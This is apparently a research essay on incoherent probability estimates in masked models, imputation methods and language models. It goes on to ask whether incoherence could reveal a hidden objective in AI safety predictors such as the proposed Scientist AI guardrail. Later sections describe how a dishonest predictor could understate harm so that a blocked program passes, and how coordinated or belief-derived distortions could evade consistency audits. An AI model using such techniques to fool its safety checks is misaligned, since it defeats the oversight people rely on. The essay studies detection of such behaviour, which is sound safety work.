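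In the rain example, a network that learns only P(X), P(Y | X) and P(Y) can still compute P(X | Y) by dividing the joint probability by P(Y). This gives P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 2/3, so the wrong answer of 0.6 never arises. The smaller set has four free numbers, compared with six in the full any-order network and three in a joint distribution. One contradiction is still possible, because the learned P(Y) might not match the value implied by P(X) and P(Y | X). Training on fewer redundant conditionals therefore leaves less room for incoherence but doesn't necessarily remove it.

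GPT-style any-order networks have an additional kind of redundancy, since their predictions can depend on the order in which they receive the visible tokens. Xue and colleagues found that such networks had higher perplexity than networks that treat the visible tokens as an unordered set. The difference disappeared when they averaged each prediction over several orderings of the same tokens, so disagreement between orderings accounted for much of the extra loss. They used the averaging only as a diagnostic because each ordering requires another pass through the network.

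One can also restrict the orders during training. In *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, Hong, Lee and Ye (2026) let the masking rate vary by position, so that some positions tend to come before others. The ordinary diffusion model, where all orders are equally likely, and the left-to-right model are both special cases, with block models in between. The left-to-right model is guaranteed to be coherent, but it doesn't learn to predict a word directly from the words on both sides.

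## Does the same incoherence appear in other estimators?

Statisticians used incompatible conditionals long before masked language models existed, usually knowingly. Modelling variables one at a time is often easier than modelling them all together, and many accepted that the resulting conditionals might not fit any joint distribution.

### Dependency networks

A dependency network is a collection of conditional distributions, one for each variable given all the others. Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2000) described the idea in *Dependency Networks for Inference, Collaborative Filtering, and Data Visualization* and fitted a separate decision tree to each conditional. Torroba Hennigen and Kim interpret BERT's one-token predictions as a dependency network too, but BERT computes all its predictions from the same weights, while the trees share only the data.

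A conference version, *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization* (posted online in 2013), warns that fitting conditionals separately is likely to make them incompatible. The exception is the extreme case where the true distribution is among the possible models, the search finds it, and the data are essentially unlimited.

One cause is that the trees can use different variables. The scoring rule penalises every extra parameter by a factor of 100, so a tree ignores a variable unless the data clearly support using it. Suppose the tree for rain uses the pavement and correctly gives a probability of 2/3 when it is wet and 0.25 when it is dry. The tree for the pavement ignores rain and always gives a 0.6 probability of wet. The odds ratio between rain and wet pavement is then 6 in the first tree and 1 in the second. Pseudo-Gibbs sampling would give P(1,1) = 0.40 just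 after each update of rain, but 0.30 just after each update of the pavement.

This kind of incoherence is visible in the network's diagram. Heckerman and colleagues state that if every conditional is positive and uses only variables that matter, every link in a coherent network must run in both directions. Under those conditions, a one-way link from pavement to rain shows that the conditionals contradict each other, without any calculation.

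The harm this does depends on the use. To recommend products, an online shop needs the probability that a customer would buy each one, given their other purchases. Each probability comes from a single tree, so the shop never has to combine answers from different trees. Heckerman and colleagues tested such recommendations on data about television viewing, visits to Microsoft's website and news stories read on MSNBC. Dependency networks were almost as accurate as Bayesian networks, which are coherent by construction, and needed less computation. *Mean Field Inference in Dependency Networks* lists part-of-speech tagging and fraud detection among the later applications.

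If someone needs a joint distribution, small errors in the conditionals should cause only small errors in the result. Heckerman and colleagues cite a proof of this by Hofmann for discrete variables with positive conditionals. In *Heckerthoughts* (2023), Heckerman adds that strong contradictions will be rare in large samples because every conditional comes from the same data, and calls such networks "almost" consistent. That is plausible when the trees are flexible enough to approach the true conditionals. If they aren't, more data won't make the conditionals agree, as in the earlier example of a network too small to produce different outputs for two questions.

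### Filling in missing data

Multiple imputation by chained equations applies the same idea to incomplete records, such as patient files with missing test results. It works as follows:

1. Fill each gap with a random draw from the recorded values of that variable.
2. Choose one incomplete variable and fit a regression that predicts it from the others, using the records that contain it. Replace its filled-in values with random draws from the regression's predictions.
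3. Do the same for every other incomplete variable, then repeat the cycle, often five or ten times.
4. Repeat the whole procedure to get several completed datasets. Analyse each one and combine the results. The variation between datasets reflects the uncertainty from the missing data.

Each regression uses a different subset of the records, much as the forecaster estimated two conditionals from separate sets of mornings. The analyst also chooses a form for each regression, and the forms may be incompatible. *On the Stationary Distribution of Iterative Imputations* (Liu, Gelman and colleagues, 2010) gives an example. Suppose that, given y, x is normal with mean β₁y + β₂y², and that, given x, y is normal with mean λx, both with variance 1. No joint distribution has both conditionals unless β₂ is zero.

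van Buuren, Brand and colleagues (2006), in *Fully conditional specification in multivariate imputation*, tested the effects with deliberately incompatible regressions. They drew 1,000 pairs of values from a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6 and deleted many of them. The correct regression for imputing the second variable is linear in the first. They replaced it with a regression on the first variable's square, or on its logarithm, and left the other regression alone. They then used the completed data to estimate the slope of the first variable on the second, which should be 0.600.

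The table gives the range of average estimates across three patterns of missing data. Coverage is the percentage of 500 runs in which the 95% confidence interval contained the true slope.

| Method | Average slope | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete records | 0.556 to 0.678 | 78 to 93% |
| Compatible regressions | 0.595 to 0.613 | 94 to 95% |
| Incompatible, with square | 0.589 to 0.601 | 94 to 95% |
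| Incompatible, with logarithm | 0.579 to 0.590 | 94 to 95% |

Van Buuren and colleagues found that incompatibility did almost no damage, and that even incompatible imputation methods were more reliable than dropping incomplete records. They conclude that incompatibility may be a relatively minor problem for imputation, but caution that they studied only simple cases.

The contradiction in this experiment was also milder than it looks. Van Buuren and colleagues checked compatibility by dividing each regression's slope by its residual variance. For two linear regressions, this check works like the odds-ratio test, because compatible regressions give the same number in both directions. With the square, the results were 0.09 and 0.92, which they call serious incompatibility. But the 0.09 is the effect of a one-unit change in the square. The first variable has a mean of 5, and near that value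 its square changes about ten times as fast as the variable. In the same units, the two directions give about 0.9 and 0.92, and they disagree noticeably only for values far from the mean. The slope under study also belongs to the regression that the researchers left correct.

Inaccuracy did more damage than incompatibility in another of their experiments, which used Irish wind speeds. All the regressions were linear, a form compatible with a joint normal distribution. Coverage for the correlation between two weather stations was 95% on simulated normal data but 79% on the real measurements, probably because real wind speeds don't follow the normal distribution closely enough.

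Liu and colleagues give theoretical conditions under which incompatible regressions are harmless. They call a set of regressions valid if each one can represent the true conditional and the true conditionals all belong to one joint model. In their example, the regression with y² is valid if the true relationship is linear, because β₂ can be zero. With valid regressions and some technical conditions, the combined estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. One condition is that the chain of imputations settles into a stable distribution, which incompatible regressions don't ensure. Even then, the imputations generally won't match those from any joint Bayesian model, and the result doesn't guarantee correct confidence intervals.

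The theorem doesn't cover van Buuren and colleagues' experiment, because a regression on the square alone can't represent a linear relationship. Its good results came from a close approximation.

### Networks trained to do inference

Newer methods replace the separate regressions with one amortized estimator. Peis and colleagues use an any-order network to fill gaps in tables and images. They note that training on random orders amounts to training the network to fill in values missing at random. They impute by averaging over several random orders of the missing values, which cancels some of the disagreement between orders. They report more accurate imputations than established methods, but accuracy doesn't show whether the network's conditionals are compatible.

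A neural process predicts an unknown function from a few of its values. For example, it might take measurements from some weather stations (the context) and give a probability distribution for the measurement at another location (the target). It usually encodes each context measurement separately and averages the codes, so the order of the measurements doesn't affect the prediction. For a fixed context, its predictions define a proper joint distribution over any set of targets, and adding another target doesn't change the predictions for the others.

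A neural process's architecture doesn't guarantee that its predictions are consistent when the context changes. Suppose a neural process gives the altered answers from the running example, with rain at station A replacing overnight rain and rain at station B replacing a wet pavement. As in an any-order model, the probability of rain at both stations then depends on which station is predicted first. Ignoring the order of the context doesn't prevent this, because each context here contains at most one measurement.

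The simplest neural processes treat the targets as independent, as a masked model does with several hidden tokens. Others add a shared random variable so that rain at A and B can be correlated. But when a measurement arrives, they compute a new distribution for that variable directly from the larger context, and the result isn't guaranteed to match what Bayes' rule would give when applied to the old distribution.

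Prior-fitted networks, such as TabPFN, learn to make predictions for tables by training on a huge number of artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior. The network takes a table of labelled rows and an unlabelled row, and predicts the missing label in a single pass. It typically treats the labelled rows as an unordered set, so shuffling them doesn't change the prediction. The order of the columns or the numbering of the classes may still matter, and the first TabPFN averaged its predictions over shuffled versions of both to reduce this effect.

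A prior-fitted network usually predicts labels from features but not the reverse, which removes one source of contradictions. But its predictions for different rows can still conflict. Let A and B be two patients without a diagnosis. Learning B's diagnosis may change the prediction for A, but the average of the possible new predictions, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current one. With the altered answers, the new prediction for A is 0.6 with probability 0.6 and 0.25 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.46, while the current prediction is 0.5.

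Networks that approximate Bayesian posteriors estimate the unknown parameters of a simulator from its output. Researchers draw parameters from a prior, run the simulator and train the network to recover the parameters. Each estimate is a proper distribution over the parameters, often a joint one. Since the network only estimates parameters from output, and not the reverse, its estimates can't be incompatible with each other in the way that a masked model's can, but they can be inconsistent with the prior and the simulator.

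Suppose the prior probability of rain is 0.5, and the simulator produces a wet pavement with probability 0.8 after rain and 0.4 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, prior × likelihood / posterior must equal the probability of a wet pavement, whether or not it rained. If the network gives 0.6 for rain after a wet pavement, the two results differ:

- Rain: 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0.67
- No rain: 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.50

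With the correct posterior of 2/3, both are 0.6. An observer can also tell which answer is wrong here, because the prior and the simulator define the problem and only the network can be in error. Many simulators produce samples but no likelihoods, but one can still average the network's posteriors over simulated data and check whether the result equals the prior. In this example the average is again 0.46 instead of 0.5.

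All three kinds of network are trained to minimise log loss, so the earlier argument about training applies. At the minimum, they give the true Bayesian answers for the artificial data, which are compatible with one another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites several studies, beginning with Müller et al. (2022), as evidence that transformers trained for this purpose can approximate Bayesian inference. This is harder for a real dataset unlike anything in the training prior, just as an unfamiliar mask pattern is harder for BERT.

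Researchers usually evaluate these networks by their accuracy, and there seem to be no measurements of their incoherence comparable to those for masked language models. Some closer evidence comes from general-purpose language models that receive a dataset as text. According to Filbry and colleagues, earlier studies found that such models weight evidence differently depending on its position in the prompt, and that their predictions are Bayesian only on average over different orderings. These models read the examples as a sequence, so they don't have even the guarantee that order won't affect their predictions.

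### Probabilities stated in words

A left-to-right model defines a coherent joint distribution over token sequences, but the probabilities it states in its answers can still be incoherent. It can be likely to write "0.35" when asked for the probability that an event will happen and "0.88" when asked for the probability that it won't, although the two should sum to 1. The laws of probability apply to the model's chance of writing each answer, but they don't require the numbers it writes in separate conversations to be consistent.

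Filbry and colleagues tested such numbers using Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together lose that person money whatever happens. The test assumes that someone who gives an event a probability of 0.35 will pay up to 0.35 for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens, or sell it for at least 0.35. A set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when it breaks the basic rules of probability.

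The study tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each, based on questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench. The table gives an example of each violation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the questions in separate chats:

| Rule | First claim | Second claim | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | It does not | 35%, 88% |
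| A narrower claim is no more probable | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | At least 75% | 60%, 80% |
| Wording doesn't matter | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict before 2027 | A death toll of four figures | 3%, 10% |

On the first pair, Gemini would pay 0.35 + 0.88 = 1.23 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out 1, so it would lose 0.23 either way. On the second pair, it would buy the 75% ticket for 0.80 and sell the 70% ticket for 0.60. Whenever the 75% ticket pays out, the 70% ticket does too, so Gemini would lose at least 0.20.

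The other models were Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B. When each question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When the related questions came one after another in the same chat, violations fell sharply for all three models. Gemini's rate was 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in only one scenario out of 30.

These rates are rough, since one violation in 30 scenarios is compatible with a true rate from near zero to about 17%. Any deviation counts as a violation, however small, so the rates don't measure how large the contradictions are. The rule about narrower claims is also easier to break, because each scenario has six thresholds and a single pair in the wrong order counts as a violation.

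Some of the violations may be sampling noise. Filbry and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt can produce different numbers each time. Asking the same question in two separate chats would show how often this happens. Filbry and colleagues also cite Simon Goldstein's argument that a model that samples its stated probabilities can't be ideally rational.

Some of the paired questions also differ slightly in meaning. One asks whether federal courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and its supposed equivalent asks whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% could both be reasonable, although the study lists them as a violation. Gemini's 30% and 35% are harder to defend, because striking down a rule also blocks it.

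Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting shared representation to keep separate conversations consistent. The drop within a single chat supports this. But a model that has already given 35% for a blockade can subtract that from 100% to get the probability of no blockade, without making a new forecast. If the model were asked about the negation first and answered 88%, subtraction would give 12% for the blockade. Each chat would be coherent, but their probabilities for a blockade would differ by a factor of about three. An any-order model behaves the same way when each prediction order has its own joint distribution.

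The study's second test used a game of Twenty Questions about animals. A model judged how well each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far. The researchers then asked it separately how probable each answer was for each animal, and combined those probabilities with Bayes' rule. The two results should agree, even if the model is wrong about the animals. Without reasoning (text a model writes to work through a problem before answering), the two results diverged substantially after a few questions for all five models tested. Reasoning reduced the gap in all three models that supported it, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

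A separate task measured accuracy by using invented proteins, for which the correct posterior was known. In one example, Gemma-4-31B gave the leading protein a probability of 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967, the correct value, with reasoning. Reasoning removes much of the error from amortization because the model can calculate an answer from the stated probabilities instead of producing it directly. But the model can only reason from information in its context, and separate chats don't share that information.

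### Which causes carry over

Neural processes, prior-fitted networks and posterior networks have the same problem as masked models. They learn to answer each query directly, and limited data, capacity or training leaves errors that make the answers incompatible. Dependency networks and chained equations also have errors from modelling choices, such as leaving out a variable or using the wrong form of regression. In all of these cases, the answers would be compatible if each were exactly right.

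A language model's stated probabilities are different, because the model could predict text perfectly and still state probabilities that contradict each other. Filbry and colleagues note that people's judgements depend on how a question is framed. Suppose that people in the training texts usually say 35% when asked whether something will happen and 88% when asked whether it won't. A model with zero excess log loss on those texts would reproduce both answers. The bound from the discussion of training still holds, but it limits incoherence in the model's predictions of text, not in the forecasts the text contains. Nobody has shown how much of the incoherence in these experiments comes from this imitation, and chat models receive further training that may change it.

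A person can also phrase the same question to a language model in endless ways, each of which is a new context, whereas a masked model has a finite number of mask patterns for a given text. Training a language model to forecast events, with a log score on what happens, would restore the link between accuracy and coherence. The best answer would then be the event's true probability given the information in the prompt, which doesn't depend on the question's wording.

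## Is incoherence evidence of a hidden objective?

A predictor that distorts one probability to influence events has to distort related probabilities too, or its answers will contradict each other. This is the main reason to think incoherence might reveal a hidden objective.

Suppose a predictor serves as a safety check on an AI agent that wants to run a program. The check blocks the program if running it would raise the log odds of serious harm by 1 or more. The predictor's best estimates (all invented) are:

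- The chance of a security breach is 10% with the program and 2.5% without it.
- A breach leads to serious harm 20% of the time, and nothing else does.

The chance of harm is therefore 2% with the program and 0.5% without it. The log odds rise by 1.40, so the check blocks the program.

Suppose the predictor favours letting the program run and reports a 1% chance of harm instead of 2%. The rise shrinks to 0.70, so the program passes. But 10% times 20% is still 2%, so anyone who asks for all three numbers will find the contradiction.

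The predictor could try to hide this by halving the chance that a breach leads to harm. That would also halve the chance of harm without the program, to 0.25%. The log odds would then rise by 1.39 and the check would block the program after all. To get the program through, the predictor has to lower the chance that this particular program causes a breach from 10% to 5%. That number may be inconsistent with its answers about the program's code, or about how often similar programs have caused breaches.

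The number of possible clashes grows with the number of variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each answer about one variable given the other 19 appears in 19 four-cell tests. If all the answers are compatible, distorting one breaks all 19 of its tests. To make the answers compatible again while keeping the distortion, at least 19 other answers must change.

Only a dishonest predictor has to coordinate its answers in this way, because accurate answers agree automatically. Filbry and colleagues found that language models already contradict themselves across separate chats when they have no apparent reason to, so it might be even harder for them to keep a false story consistent.

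### The Scientist AI proposal

This reasoning matters most for systems that people would trust because they are supposed to have no aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. One intended use is as a safety check on AI agents.

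Exact answers would require summing over every possible cause of the observations, so the inference machine is an amortized estimator and its answers are approximate.

Bengio and colleagues argue that these answers converge to the correct probabilities as computing power grows. With finite computing power, they expect errors, and they write that a network's immediate answers "are not always very coherent". To remedy this, they propose letting the system generate explanations before it answers and requiring each explanation to be internally coherent, as measured by the joint probability of its statements.

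LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is now developing the system. The non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides the work between a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which estimates their probability. The generator may produce misleading arguments, but the estimator has to be neutral.

Two features of the training are meant to keep it neutral. Contextualization turns a claim such as "the Earth is flat" into a record that a particular source made the claim, and the estimator separately judges whether the claim is true. Consequence invariance means that training never uses information about what happened, or would happen, because of the estimator's predictions. Training therefore doesn't reward a biased prediction for leading to some preferred outcome.

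Fornasiere and colleagues also argue that a persistent goal requires many coordinated choices, which a randomly initialised network is unlikely to make by chance. Bengio (2025) illustrates this with Go in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If only one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play has a 10^-200 chance of choosing a good move every time. He argues that predictors able to pursue difficult goals make up a similarly tiny fraction of all possible predictors.

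However, training can easily find something extremely rare if it rewards every step towards it. AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman by training on games it had generated itself, with winning as the target. The argument for the Scientist AI therefore depends at least as much on consequence invariance as on rarity.

### What is proved and what is assumed

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument formal. Its predictor is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities implied by a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. A guardrail withholds an answer if, by the predictor's own estimates, releasing it would raise the log odds of a specified harm too much, as in the example of the program. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise the log odds of that harm beyond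 a separate limit for the whole system.

The argument concerns harms that no single mistake could cause. To bring one about, a predictor would have to underestimate the risk on many queries, in ways that fit together. Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands with similar training loss and define two quantities:

- R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
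- C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band.

Their theorem gives an upper bound of C × R on the probability of having a dangerous predictor at any step of training. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (both invented), the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is that after training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too.

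The theorem assumes that a finite C exists. It doesn't prove that C × R is small, and the paper gives informal arguments for that instead. The paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" for what follows from the definitions and requirements, and "claim" and "assumption" for the rest. It also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched the Bayesian posterior exactly.

One argument for a small R uses the example of a chatbot that gradually harms its users' mental health. Suppose the harm requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, then a fraction of 10^-20,000 make all of them. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network, the errors are unlikely to be independent because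 all the answers depend on the same weights. If 1% of predictors generally underestimate the risk of this kind of conversation, the fraction that make all 10,000 errors could be close to 1%.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, treating each predictor's deviation from the posterior as a direction in a high-dimensional space. Suppose the space has 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if those 100 account for at least 10% of its squared deviation instead of the expected 1%. If all directions are equally likely, the fraction of predictors that are dangerous is below 10^-313 by the appendix's formula. The authors acknowledge that this result can fail if harmful deviations lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

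That is a real possibility with log loss, which penalises errors about rare events lightly. Reporting a 1% chance of harm when the correct figure is 2% adds about 0.004 nats to the expected loss on that query. The design requires training to give safety queries a non-negligible weight. This should help, but nobody has measured whether it helps enough.

Bengio and colleagues also argue informally that if an explanation only appears to support its conclusion, the probabilities of its statements must violate some constraint, and training penalises the violation. For example, a 10% chance of a breach and a 20% chance of harm after a breach imply at least a 2% chance of harm, so they can't support an estimate of 1%. They acknowledge the remaining worry that a network might contain an internal process that pursues a goal while giving "generally coherent explanations". They reply that such a process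 would either show up in the explanations or need the kind of coordinated errors that they argue are rare.

### From a contradiction to a goal

Bengio and colleagues use consistency as part of the training objective. They also suggest consistency checks to test whether the predictor understands its queries. For instance, it should give the same answer when a query is paraphrased or translated. They do not propose using incoherence to detect hidden objectives.

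The paper argues that a predictor with a hidden objective would contradict itself unless it coordinated its errors. Using incoherence to detect hidden objectives would require the converse, that a predictor which contradicts itself probably has one. The paper also gives a reason to doubt the converse, since it states that the predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". If contradictions are expected even without a hidden objective, finding one is little evidence that such an objective exists.

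The authors face a similar problem with consequence invariance. They define an invariant predictor as one whose answers stay the same when futures that the prior treats alike are swapped. A predictor could fail this test because it favours one such future over another, or merely because its errors are uneven. The authors say that an untrained predictor would almost certainly fail. They therefore require invariance of the training process, not of every predictor it produces.

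Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. The odds that a network has a hidden objective are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is with a hidden objective than without one. The table starts from a 1% probability of a hidden objective, and all its numbers are invented:

| Observation | Frequency without a hidden objective | Frequency with one | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
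|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1% |
| Large violations | 30% | 60% | 2 | 2% |
| No large violations | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.6% |
| A pattern that is rare without a goal | 0.6% | 60% | 100 | 50% |

The first row is probably close to the truth for masked models, since researchers have found incoherence in every one they tested for compatibility. If all masked models are incoherent, we can't use incoherence to distinguish between them.

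In the second row, large violations are a weak warning sign even though hidden objectives double their rate. Of 1,000 networks, 10 have a hidden objective and 990 don't. Large violations appear in 6 of the 10 and 297 of the 990, so only 6 of the 303 networks with large violations have a hidden objective.

Running more tests adds less evidence than it seems to, because the tests would not be independent. A network that fails one because it is too small, or because its training stopped early, will probably fail the others for the same reason. Ten independent tests with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would together give a ratio of 1,024 and raise the probability of a hidden objective from 1% to 91%, but ten failures with a shared cause might be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

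Nobody knows how often incoherence occurs in networks with and without hidden objectives. Researchers can estimate the rate without a hidden objective by testing ordinary networks, but to estimate the rate with one, they need networks known to have one.

### Distortion without contradiction

The table assumes that hidden objectives make large violations more common, but they could also make them rarer. If large violations occurred in 30% of networks without a hidden objective and only 20% of networks with one, finding a large violation would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 1% to 0.7%.

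In the rain example, a predictor that wants to report 0.6 instead of 2/3 for rain given a wet pavement can also lower its answer for a wet pavement given rain from 0.8 to 0.75. All four answers then come from a single joint distribution:

| | Inconsistency score | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One accidental error | 0.0010 | 0.0057 |
| Deliberate distortion with a matching second error | 0 | 0.0092 |

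The deliberate distortion makes the predictor less accurate but gives it a perfect coherence score. An auditor who relied on that score would clear this predictor and investigate the one that had not been deliberately distorted.

Coordinated errors can also be very simple. Suppose a predictor halves the odds of "yes" in all four answers, which changes the probabilities from 0.80, 0.40, 0.67 and 0.25 to 0.67, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.14. Every answer is wrong, but the odds ratio is still 6 in both directions, so the predictor passes the four-cell test. If it instead doubled or halved each answer's odds at random, the two odds ratios would disagree in 10 of the 16 possible cases, by a factor of 4 or 16.

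An auditor could also ask for the marginal probabilities. If the predictor halves those odds too, predicting X first gives a probability of 0.222 for rain and a wet pavement, and predicting Y first gives 0.214. These contradict each other, but by less than the 0.40 and 0.36 that result from the single accidental error.

This crude distortion would not change the guardrail's result, however. The guardrail compares the log odds of harm with and without an action, and lowering both by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. A particular action would get through only if the predictor understated how much that action raises the odds of harm.

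The predictor could do this coherently by calculating all its other answers from one false belief. In the earlier example, it could set the chance of a breach from the program at 5% and derive the rest from that. That belief might still clash with evidence about the program, but the predictor would not need to work out 19 separate repairs. Penalising contradictions during training may encourage networks to calculate related answers from shared beliefs, which would make honest networks more coherent but could do the same for dishonest ones. No experiment seems to have tested this.

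Bengio and colleagues expect that a predictor steering towards harm would generally conflict with constraints on paraphrase, entailment and contradiction. Those constraints alone don't rule out a coherent falsehood, because a predictor can give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase. The training objective used by Bengio and colleagues also penalises coherent departures from the Bayesian posterior, because it is zero only at that posterior. An auditor who has only the predictor's answers can't calculate this penalty.

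### Systematic and random errors

Research on AI failures sometimes treats inconsistency as a sign that a system is *not* pursuing a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They usually asked the same model each question at least 30 times, then split its error into bias, the error of the average answer, and variance, the spread of the answers around that average. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

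Despite its name, this quantity has little to do with incompatible conditionals. Suppose again that the correct probability of rain given a wet pavement is 2/3, and that a model's other three answers are correct:

- A model that always answers 0.6 has bias but no variance. Its error-incoherence is 0, although its four answers are incompatible.
- A model that answers 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low at random has variance but no bias. Its error-incoherence is 1, although its average answer fits the other three exactly.

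A masked model normally returns the same probabilities for the same input, so it can be badly incoherent without any variation between samples. A left-to-right model can produce a different answer each time someone samples from it, even though its distribution is coherent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more random.

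Larger Qwen3 models made more systematic errors on easy questions but tended to make more random errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimises a function step by step. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the transformers learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

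These results lend some support to the view that sustained, coordinated deception is difficult. Hägele and colleagues point out that random errors usually accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. But correction can work well. When they averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. The results also come from 2025 language models, and newer ones may behave differently.

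The study provides less evidence about hidden objectives. Systematic errors don't require a goal, since a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time. An average over many questions can also hide a goal that affects only a few. Suppose that 75% of a model's error is random and that every question contributes equally to the total. If a hidden objective made the errors on 1% of the questions entirely systematic, the random share would fall only to about 74%. The researchers did not test models known to have hidden objectives, and they write that extracting hidden goals remains important.

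### When size and pattern could matter

Ordinary networks also contradict themselves, but the size of the contradictions and where they occur might still be evidence of a hidden objective. As the last row of the table shows, an observation that is 100 times as common in networks with a hidden objective as in those without one would raise the probability of a hidden objective from 1% to about 50%.

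In masked models, ordinary incoherence tends to be larger when the model is uncertain, when the words depend strongly on each other, and when the text is unlike the training data. A large contradiction on an easy, familiar question would therefore be harder to explain as an ordinary error, especially if an important decision depended on the answer. In an accurate model, low excess log loss also limits the inconsistency score, so a high score on queries closely related to ones the model answers accurately would be harder to explain in the same way.

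The Scientist AI's design may make a false story harder to maintain. Its predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it has to produce the same story each time without access to its earlier answers. But the weights stay the same, so a false belief stored in them would be available for every query.

The direction of the errors may be more informative than the contradictions themselves. Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention can be recognised when a system reliably produces an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. Suppose an auditor finds 20 cases where a predictor's direct estimate of harm differs from the estimate implied by its other answers, and the direct estimate is lower every time. If both directions were equally likely and the cases were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a million.

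The auditor can't safely assume either condition. A network that generally underestimates rare events could produce all 20 errors without having a hidden objective. To judge whether the pattern is suspicious, the auditor would need to know how often it appears in similar networks that have no hidden objective.

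## What would separate deliberate distortion from ordinary incoherence?

A residual is the signed gap between a model's answer and the value that its other answers imply. In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a language model forecast the next day's return on a stock. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 for between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two narrower ranges sum to 0.7833, so the residual for the wider range is +0.0334.

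For rare events, a difference of logarithms is more useful. The predictor that gave a 1% chance of harm when its other answers implied 2% has a residual of ln(0.01/0.02) = −0.69. The sign depends on which answer the auditor examines. The same predictor gave a 20% chance of harm after a breach when its other two answers implied 10%, so the residual for that answer is +0.69. The auditor therefore has to choose the answer beforehand, and the natural choice is the one that affects a decision.

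### Predicted patterns

Ordinary incoherence and deliberate distortion should produce large residuals in different places. Ordinary incoherence comes from limited data, capacity and training, none of which depends on how people use an answer. A predictor with a hidden objective has reason to distort only the answers that affect whether that objective is met.

| Residuals | If the error is ordinary | If the predictor distorts its answers | Tested? |
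|---|---|---|---|
| On rare or strange text | Larger | No special pattern | Yes, in models with no implanted objective |
| Between strongly dependent variables | Larger | No special pattern | Yes, in the same kind of model |
| With unfamiliar mask patterns | Larger | No special pattern | Only in part |
| When a decision depends on the answer | No larger than on matched queries | Larger | No |
| Direction | May lean either way, whatever the consequences | Towards the favoured outcome | Not for an implanted objective |

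A bias in one direction is weak evidence of deliberate distortion by itself, because Wagner and colleagues found one in models with no implanted objective. An auditor would learn more by changing only the consequences of an answer and checking whether the residual changes.

Andrews and Sarkar came close to this test while studying how prompts affect coherence. They added short notes to otherwise identical questions for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Incoherence rose significantly with a note that the person asking had invested about 10% of their savings in the company, but it also rose with a note that the person had had coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%. An auditor who tried only the investment note might have concluded that the model was responding to the stakes, so the test should include an equally irrelevant note for comparison. The study also measured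 only the size of the incoherence, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts moved in the investor's favour.

Another possible test uses symmetry. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step. A predictor announces the probability of an upward move, and any announcement between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual probability. A predictor with the objective of getting the number to 5 can announce 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Every announcement is accurate, so checking forecasts against results would not reveal the objective.

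Reversing up and down does reveal the preference. In this setting, a neutral predictor that gives a 3/4 chance of an upward move at 3 would give a 3/4 chance of a downward move at −3, whereas the one steering towards 5 predicts an upward move in both places. However, a predictor steering towards 0 passes the test, because 0 is its own mirror image. Real questions also rarely have exact mirror images, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their symmetry requirement is hard to test from a system's answers alone.

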